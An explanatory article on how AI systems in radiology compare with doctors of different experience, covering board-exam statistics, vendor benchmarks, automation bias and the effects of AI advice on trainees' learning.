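Board examinations seem to offer a ready-made scale for comparing AI with doctors, because thousands of doctors have taken them and an official body has set the pass mark. Trainees in the United Kingdom have to pass the examination for Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists (FRCR). The version that Shelmerdine and colleagues used in 2022 to test a commercial AI tool included a rapid-reading section, in which candidates had 35 minutes to interpret 30 X-rays and needed 27 correct to pass, according to Health Imaging's *AI 'candidate' fails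 to pass mock radiology boards*.

The tool passed two of the ten mock examinations and was 79.5% accurate overall on the X-rays it was designed to read. The 26 recently qualified radiologists averaged 84.8% accuracy and four passes out of ten, although they had already passed the real examination.

The explanation is partly arithmetic. If a candidate has the same chance of being right on every X-ray, the number of right answers out of 30 follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of getting at least 27 right is as follows.

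| True accuracy | Chance of passing one examination | Passes expected in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | 1.2 |
| 85% | 32% | 3.2 |
| 90% | 65% | 6.5 |
| 95% | 94% | 9.4 |

These are close to the actual results of two passes for the tool and four for the radiologists. A candidate with exactly the required 90% accuracy fails about one time in three. A system with 80% accuracy has a 73% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, so a company that could choose which attempt to publish would usually be able to report a pass.

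A small difference in accuracy can decide whether a model passes the examination, and with 30 cases the result is often wrong. The examination works better for people because they also have to pass several other parts, and all trainees have done years of assessed clinical work before they sit it.

### Text questions and image questions

The British test consists entirely of images. Other radiology examinations also include questions that candidates can answer from knowledge alone, such as which disease typically causes a set of symptoms. Language models do best on those questions, so a combined score can hide poor image reading.

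Radiology residents take the American in-training examination every year to measure their progress. On 106 of its questions, OpenAI's o1 model answered 76 correctly (71.7%), GPT-4o 74 (69.8%) and o3 73 (68.9%). Only three questions separate first place from third, so the ranking means very little.

If 63 of the 106 questions need an image and 43 do not, a model could match o1's total of 76 by getting 41 text questions (95%) and 35 image questions (56%) right. Another model could reach 76 with 29 text questions (67%) and 47 image questions (75%), and it would be much more useful for reading scans. A resident who scores 72% has usually learned both kinds of material together over the same rotations, so the total is a better summary of the resident than of the model.

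The researchers analyzed text and image questions separately. They also rewrote 63 image questions, keeping the original pictures, to check whether models were recalling published questions instead of reasoning. Besides raw accuracy, they calculated an adjusted accuracy that took account of the reasoning behind each answer. A model can choose the right option for a bad reason, and the same reasoning could lead to a mistake with a patient.

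Results on the Japanese board examination were similar. Morton's *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam* describes a study led by Yuichiro Hirano of the University of Tokyo, which tested eight models in 2025. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, and the researchers called these models' progress since a similar test in June 2024 a "substantial leap". Radiologists rated how sound the models' answers were and gave these two good ratings.

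Hirano and colleagues tested the models on the questions with and without the images. The difference between the two scores is an estimate of how much a model gains from seeing the scan, which can't be determined from the total score alone. If a model scores 70% with the images and 65% without them, the images add only five percentage points, and most of its success comes from the wording of the questions and its medical knowledge. A radiologist would lose far more points without the images on questions that ask for a diagnosis from a scan.

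The same Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 both scored below GPT-5's 30% on RadLE, and so below the trainees, although six months after that study they could easily have been described as having performed well on a specialist examination. The results are compatible because the tests measure different things. An examination question usually includes a description of the patient and a short list of answers, whereas RadLE requires naming the diagnosis from one image.

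### Quiz cases

Comparisons of AI models with people on published quiz cases often include people at several stages of training. AuntMinnie's *LLMs outperform medical student in solving imaging cases* reports that general-purpose models did better than a medical student but worse than a radiologist in training and a junior faculty member on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each case combined an image with a written description of the patient.

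The models' accuracy was about the same with or without the image and fell when the text was shorter, so their apparent position between student and resident reflected how well they reasoned from the written description. Similarly, Asadi and colleagues found that leading models kept most of their accuracy on standard medical tests without any images. A medical student would presumably have struggled without the image, so the same score reflects different skills in a model and a student.

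AuntMinnie's *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day* describes a test that compared seven models with two senior radiologists. The test used 95 Case of the Day questions from the Radiological Society of North America's 2024 annual meeting and 76 from the 2023 meeting. OpenAI's o1 scored 59%, and the difference from the radiologists was not statistically significant.

With 95 questions, a score of 59% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, not counting uncertainty from the choice of radiologists. The study can't show that o1 read scans as well as senior radiologists in general. It also can't show where o1 would rank among trainees, because none took part. A few months later, GPT-5, a newer model from the same company, scored 53 points below the four radiologists on RadLE. The change from parity to that gap probably has more to do with the test than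 with the model, because quiz questions come with more help than a single image does.

| Test | Human readers | Result for the best models | Main weakness as a human scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadLE version 1 | 4 specialists, 4 trainees | Below trainees in September 2025; level or above in November | 50 cases, and trainees of different years in one group |
| RadLE 2.0 | Radiologists | Nearly level on accuracy, behind on the confidence score | The score rewards claiming certainty above 50% |
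| Image Challenge | Student, trainee, junior faculty | Between student and trainee | The models hardly used the images |
| Case of the Day | 2 senior radiologists | No significant difference | Two readers and no trainees |

### Harrison.Rad 1.5 and a company's own examination

Harrison.Rad 1.5, released in July 2026, falls between the two kinds of system. It accepts images and text, such as the patient's history, and drafts reports, but Harrison.ai built it for radiology alone. According to the launch announcement published by AI Spectrum India, it is the only AI model to pass the FRCR 2B Short Case examination, and every other radiology-specific or general-purpose model the company tested failed. Axis Imaging News reports that the company used test data from outside sources.

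The result is plausible, since a model trained on many radiology reports should do well on X-rays. But the company tested its own product, and the Short Case paper is only one part of the final British examination, which also includes an oral. The claim that no other model passed also depends on the pass mark. It could be true even if another model were practically equal, scoring one case lower and just missing the pass mark.

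The company also reports results on its own benchmark, RadBench. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a set of 497 questions that clinicians wrote about 105 X-ray cases. Of the questions, 378 are closed (yes/no or multiple choice) and 119 are open. They cover whether a finding is present, where it is and on which side, what the diagnosis is, and what type of scan is shown. Radiologists would find the last kind trivial, so an overall score mixes trivial tasks with difficult ones. Because there are nearly five questions per case, the answers are not independent, and the benchmark's precision is closer to that of 105 separate questions than of 497.

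The open questions are harder to mark than multiple-choice questions. Some of the company's measures, such as ROUGE and BLEU, count how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. "There is a fracture of the left hip" and "There is a fracture of the right hip" share seven of their eight words, but if the left hip is broken, a surgeon who relied on the second would operate on the wrong leg. The company therefore also uses measures that extract the findings and diagnoses from an answer, and a language model that judges the answers.

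Scores can depend on how an answer is worded. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* gives Claude Opus 4.7 the lowest result of the models compared, 31.9%, on the company's Findings-Diagnosis score, and suggests that its responses may have departed from the format radiologists expect. If so, the score reflects style as well as accuracy, and models trained on radiology reports have an advantage unrelated to how well they read the image. Examiners can recognise a correct diagnosis even when it is worded unusually, so having radiologists mark a sample of the answers without knowing which system wrote them, as in RadLE, would show how much of the difference comes from format.

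Part of RadBench comes from MedPix, a public teaching atlas that the US National Library of Medicine has permanently withdrawn. Models may have learned from those cases while the atlas was online, and outsiders can no longer check the answers against the original pages.

### What passing an examination shows

When a person passes a board examination, the result is evidence that they can do more than answer its questions. Candidates have already spent years interpreting scans under supervision, so examiners can assume that someone who recognises 27 of 30 X-rays also knows when an image is too poor to interpret, when to phone the surgeon and when to look at last year's scan. People acquire these skills together, so a test of some of them is evidence of the others.

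An AI system can acquire the skill that an examination tests without acquiring a radiologist's other skills. The 2022 tool missed fractures that all 26 radiologists found, and the leading models in RadLE 2.0 gave wrong diagnoses with high confidence even though their accuracy was close to the radiologists'. A human candidate with a similar examination score would be unlikely to make either kind of mistake, and the pass mark was not designed to detect them.

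A pass also shows only that a system reached at least the minimum standard for one paper, somewhere near the end of training. It does not show whether the system performs like a newly qualified radiologist or one with 20 years' practice. A fail is equally hard to interpret, because the 2022 tool failed eight mock examinations and the radiologists in the same study failed six on average.

Scores are more informative than pass or fail results. If the examining body published the distribution of candidates' marks by year of training, researchers could report, for example, that a system scored at the 40th percentile of third-year residents, with a confidence interval reflecting the number of cases. The in-training examination is better suited to this than a board examination because residents take it repeatedly during training. Researchers would still need to report results on image questions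 separately, since a percentile on a mixed paper could come mostly from the text questions.

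## How readers of different experience use AI advice

A radiologist who works with an AI system has to decide on each scan whether to trust it. Standalone testing doesn't measure that decision, so a system's accuracy relative to radiologists doesn't show how much it will help a trainee or a specialist. When doctors read brain MRI scans with help from a language model, the least experienced gained most. In experiments with wrong advice, less experienced readers were also the easiest to mislead. But in the largest study, of 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays, experience hardly predicted who would benefit.

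### Accepting and rejecting suggestions

Suppose an AI system gets 80% of scans right, a trainee 70% and a specialist 90%, and each person's mistakes are independent of the system's. Out of 100 scans, only the system is right on 24 and only the trainee is right on 14. For the specialist, the numbers are 8 and 18. If a reader accepts a share g of the good corrections and a share w of the bad ones, then

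accuracy with help = accuracy alone + g × (share of scans only the system gets right) − w × (share only the reader gets right)

| What the reader does when the system disagrees | Trainee | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 70% | 90% |
| Accepts half of the good and half of the bad corrections | 75% | 85% |
| Accepts three-quarters of the good and a quarter of the bad | 84.5% | 91.5% |
| Always accepts it | 80% | 80% |

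Readers who can't tell good suggestions from bad ones move towards the system's accuracy, which helps trainees and hurts specialists. Readers who can tell them apart may do better than either they or the system would alone. But judging a suggestion takes much of the same knowledge as making the diagnosis, so trainees, who have more to gain, are probably also worse at it, as the first-year residents were in the knee MRI study.

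### Brain MRI and the quality of the description

AuntMinnieEurope reports that Severin Schramm and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich studied 12 doctors reading 40 difficult brain MRI scans. Four were neuroradiologists, four were radiology residents, and four were neurology or neurosurgery residents with no formal radiology training. For each scan, the doctor described the findings in writing and listed up to three possible diagnoses. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then suggested diagnoses based on that description and the patient's history, and the doctor could revise the list. The researchers also gave the descriptions to two other models.

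| Readers | Right diagnosis in top three, alone | Three models, using these readers' descriptions | Readers with GPT-4.1 | Net share of mistakes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurology and neurosurgery residents | 43.2% | 63.2–67.1% | 62.6% | 34% |
| Radiology residents | 59.6% | 71.8–77.6% | 74.4% | 37% |
| Neuroradiologists | 83.1% | 78.8–83.8% | 87.5% | 26% |

For the same patients, the models scored about 16 points higher with descriptions from neuroradiologists than with those from doctors without radiology training. Independent experts rated the neuroradiologists' descriptions as the most correct and complete. A model used this way can't be matched to a single level of human skill, because its score depends on who describes the scan.

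The neuroradiologists improved by only 4.4 points with AI advice, which chance could explain (p = 0.086). *The Expertise Paradox*, the preprint of the study, reports that each additional year of experience was associated with a smaller benefit (p = 0.005). Much of this pattern arises because a reader who is right 83% of the time has few mistakes left to correct. As a share of their mistakes, the three groups' gains were much closer.

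ReachMD's *Examining LLM Assistance in Brain Tumor MRI Interpretation* (2026) describes a test on 127 brain tumours. With a language model's suggestions, three trainees improved their accuracy from 62.5% to 81.1%, and two board-certified neuroradiologists improved theirs from 80.7% to 90.2%. The trainees gained about twice as many percentage points, but both groups made about half as many mistakes as before. The models were given a structured radiology report that the readers did not have, so part of the gain may have come from the radiologist who wrote it.

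*LLM Support in Brain MRI Shows an Expertise Paradox* reports that a few of the Munich readers replaced a right diagnosis with a wrong one, more corrected a wrong diagnosis, and some rejected correct AI suggestions. Confidence rose most among the neurology and neurosurgery residents, whose final accuracy was still the lowest.

### Mammograms in Singapore

In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025), 17 readers interpreted mammograms from 500 women, half of whom had cancer. Each reader interpreted all the cases without AI, then did so again after a month's break with an AI system's risk scores and heatmaps. The residents classed as "junior" were in their third or fourth year.

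| Readers | Sensitivity alone | Sensitivity with AI | Specificity alone | Specificity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 junior residents | 56.9% | 61.6% | 94.6% | 96.3% |
| 4 senior residents | 55.4% | 64.1% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| 4 consultants | 68.5% | 70.5% | 96.0% | 97.0% |

In a set with 250 cancers, the average junior resident detected about 12 more with AI, the average senior resident 22 more and the average consultant 5 more. The consultants' gain could easily be due to chance (P = 0.35). The residents' specificity did not fall, so their gains did not come from a looser threshold for calling cancer. Senior residents gained more than juniors, so the benefit did not shrink steadily with experience.

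The evidence is weaker for AUC, the study's main measure. The juniors' AUC rose by 0.008 (95% confidence interval −0.011 to 0.027) and the seniors' by 0.027 (−0.014 to 0.068). The system alone had an AUC of 0.93, and both groups of residents scored lower even when they could see its output. They must have rejected some of its good advice, or accepted it only where they already agreed.

The unaided session always came first, so familiarity with the cases may account for part of the gain. The Munich study has a similar weakness. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the problem in their own study, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*. Ten Romanian residents reassessed 223 breasts while seeing the AI output and their own earlier answers, and changed the BI-RADS category in 9.7% of readings. Among the breasts that experts considered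 suspicious, the share the residents also called suspicious rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. No group reread the mammograms unaided, so it is unclear how much of that rise a second look alone would have produced.

### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to favour suggestions from an automated system, even over one's own correct judgement. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by showing 27 radiologists BI-RADS categories suggested by a purported AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The last two columns of the table apply the published results to two invented error rates.

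| Radiologists | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Overall if 10% of suggestions are wrong | Overall if 30% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 74% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 76% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 79% | 71% |

The least and most experienced radiologists differed in accuracy by less than 3 percentage points when the AI's suggestions were right, but by 26 points when they were wrong. A test in which the AI is nearly always right can therefore make beginners appear almost as accurate as specialists. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category, which in practice would mean unnecessary further tests.

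Diagnostic Imaging reports one limitation, that the radiologists never read the mammograms without AI suggestions. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard, and the inexperienced radiologists might have done worse on them anyway. But a fall from about 80% to 20% is too large for difficulty alone to explain.

In a study published in August 2026, researchers at Seoul National University Hospital separated the effect of readers' expertise from that of the advice's persuasiveness. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* explains that they first worked alone and then received help from one of two models, chosen at random. GPT-5, which worked from descriptions written by radiologists, was right on 76% of cases, and GPT-4o, which worked from the images, was right on 27%. The gap in accuracy thus reflects both the model and the input.

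AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that greater expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion from the model (odds ratio 0.54), while a better rationale raised them (1.71). At a starting acceptance rate of 40%, for example, greater expertise would lower the rate to 26% and a better rationale would raise it to 53%. Good rationales also made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions. In one case, the model misdiagnosed a benign-looking tumour of the lung's lining as a soft-tissue cancer and gave a persuasive rationale, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. In another, it correctly diagnosed a fungal infection and argued the diagnosis well, and three readers who had been wrong changed their answers.

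The format of an explanation matters too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 quiz cases, some with help from GPT-4. Those who saw its step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw a ranked list of five diagnoses gave the same wrong answer 63% to 80% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw a single diagnosis or the step-by-step reasoning. These percentages come from only four to seven cases per format and include radiologists who would have made the same mistake without advice.

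An AI system can mislead readers by failing to mark a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a July 2026 study led from the University of Nottingham, in which ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms with and without commercial software. On the 14 cancers that the software missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras also recorded slightly fewer fixations on these images when readers used the software. On the 14 healthy cases that the software wrongly marked, specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The software showed a score beside each mark, and a low score may have reassured readers about a spot that had worried them before.

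Evidence from pathology, where doctors examine tissue under a microscope, also suggests that experience protects readers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images. In 7% of cases, wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement. More experienced participants relied on the AI less, but those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. In Seoul, by contrast, more confident readers were less likely to accept wrong suggestions. The results may differ because confidence in one's own diagnosis is not the same as confidence in an answer that already includes the AI's advice.

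### Do weaker readers really gain most?

Reviews have often suggested that less experienced readers benefit more from AI advice, but the evidence is limited. Zhao and colleagues found that pattern in several cancer studies, but many of the experience groups contained only one reader. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* reports gains in sensitivity of 17.4 points for junior readers and 11 for senior readers looking for lung nodules on CT. It cautions against comparing these gains, because only one study covered senior readers and studies defined "junior" differently. Earlier studies also disagreed, and *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians’ Performance*, an older review of chest imaging, cites some in which the more experienced doctors gained most.

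Regression to the mean can make AI advice appear to help weak readers and harm strong ones even when it has no effect. For example, 100 radiologists might all have a true accuracy of 75%. If each reads 50 scans alone, luck gives their scores a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the lowest-scoring quarter will average about 67% and the highest about 83%. If they all read again with software that has no effect, both quarters will average about 75%, because their earlier luck doesn't carry over. The lowest quarter will appear to have gained 8 points and the highest to have lost 8.

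To reduce bias, researchers can sort readers by their accuracy on one set of cases and measure their gain from AI on another, a method called split sampling. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) did this with 140 radiologists and 324 chest X-ray cases in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*. The radiologists gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each of 15 findings, and the researchers measured error as the distance from the reference answer. When they used the same cases to measure error without AI and benefit from AI, each extra point of error was associated with 0.36 points more benefit (P < 0.001). With separate cases, the association was no longer significant.

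Experience did not predict how much radiologists benefited from AI. Yu and colleagues tried to predict the benefit from each radiologist's years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools. Radiologists predicted to benefit more improved by 0.070 points, while those predicted to benefit less improved by 0.091. The effect on individuals ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 1.4, and radiologists who were better without AI were generally still better with it. The quality of the advice mattered much more. When the system's probability was within 20 points of the reference answer, the radiologists' average error fell by 0.7 points. In the few cases where it was off by more than 80 points, their error rose by 17 points.

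The results from Yu and colleagues do not contradict the brain MRI study. Schramm and colleagues grouped readers by training before anyone saw a scan, so regression to the mean can't explain why the residents gained more. The groups ranged from doctors with no radiology training to neuroradiologists, and the cases were hard enough for a subspecialty examination. Yu and colleagues studied only radiologists, reading a common kind of scan, and the average benefit was close to zero, which left little for experience to predict. Experience probably predicts the benefit across a wide range of skill, but it is a poor guide to which of two qualified radiologists should have the software.

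Small groups can still give similarly misleading results. The senior residents in Singapore surprisingly had slightly lower sensitivity than the juniors when reading alone. If those four residents scored below their usual level by chance in the first session, part of their 8.7-point gain was a return to that level.

### Learning with AI in view

A trainee who scores higher with AI on the screen may not have learned anything. In *Improving the diagnostic performance of inexperienced readers for thyroid nodules*, 26 readers raised their accuracy on ultrasound images from 68.0% to 71.2% by studying 3,000 cases. Seeing an AI system's output then raised it to 75.8%. The second gain was larger, but it might disappear without the system. To measure learning, researchers have to test trainees without AI afterwards.

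Few studies have tested whether AI helps radiology residents learn, and their results conflict. *Learning from the machine* describes eight residents who read 150 chest X-rays and then split into two equivalent groups to read 200 more, one with detection software as a second reader and one without. According to the paper's full title, AI assistance is "not an effective learning tool", but with four residents per group, the study could have detected only a large benefit. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial of 12 residents learning to classify breast ultrasound images. Afterwards, those who studied with software scored 52, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone.

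The difference may depend on whether the AI corrects readers' answers or shows its own first, which can take the place of practice. *RadGame* (Baharoon, Raissi and colleagues, 2025) used AI only for feedback. Medical students marked abnormalities on 375 chest X-rays and then saw the right location and a short AI-written explanation of anything they had missed. Their accuracy improved by 68%, compared with 17% for students who only looked at X-rays with the answers already drawn. The comparison does not separate the effect of AI from that of active practice, and the final test repeated the cases from the first test. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* contrasts two other trials with medical students. One found that AI training with 100 practice cases improved the detection of hip fractures, and the other, with only 15 cases, found no difference on chest X-rays.

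Residents seem willing to rely on such tools. In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025), eight residents scored the severity of COVID-19 on 150 chest X-rays and asked for AI help in 70% of cases when they could choose. They made smaller errors with the AI's help and resisted its larger mistakes.

Over the long term, using AI could lead to deskilling, the loss of a skill that a doctor already had, or never-skilling, the failure to develop it in the first place. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study that measured deskilling directly. After four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopy, 19 experienced doctors detected precancerous growths in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists objections to this evidence: the patients before and after differed, the study did not report how long the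 doctors spent looking, and the number of growths detected per procedure did not fall significantly. According to *AI as Teammate* (2026), there is no direct evidence of never-skilling in clinical trainees. It would also be harder to notice than deskilling, since there is no earlier performance to compare with.

Wu (2026) argues in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that radiologists can safely hand a task to software only if they understand the task well enough to notice the software's mistakes. The Seoul and mammography results are consistent with this. If AI help slowed the growth of expertise, it would also weaken the main protection against bad AI advice.

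### A learning curve that may move

The learning curves used to match AI systems to a level of radiologist experience mostly describe people who trained without AI. If trainees now learn faster or more slowly, the same system will correspond to a different level of experience.

The ankle X-ray curve that Pusic and colleagues fitted to residents and fellows shows roughly how large the effect is. The first row of the table comes from that curve, and the other two rows are invented.

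| How trainees learn | X-rays to close half of the gap | Accuracy after 247 X-rays | Practice equivalent to an AI system with 78% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2016 | 45 | 78% | 247 X-rays |
| Faster, with AI feedback | 22.5 | 81% | About 124 |
| More slowly, because AI gives the answers | 90 | 74% | About 494 |

Published evidence doesn't show which of the last two rows is closer to the truth, and a hospital could match either depending on how it uses the software. Anyone who claims that a system performs like a second-year resident should therefore state when the residents trained and whether they used AI. Testing each year's residents without AI on the same secret set of cases would show whether the curve is moving and in which direction.
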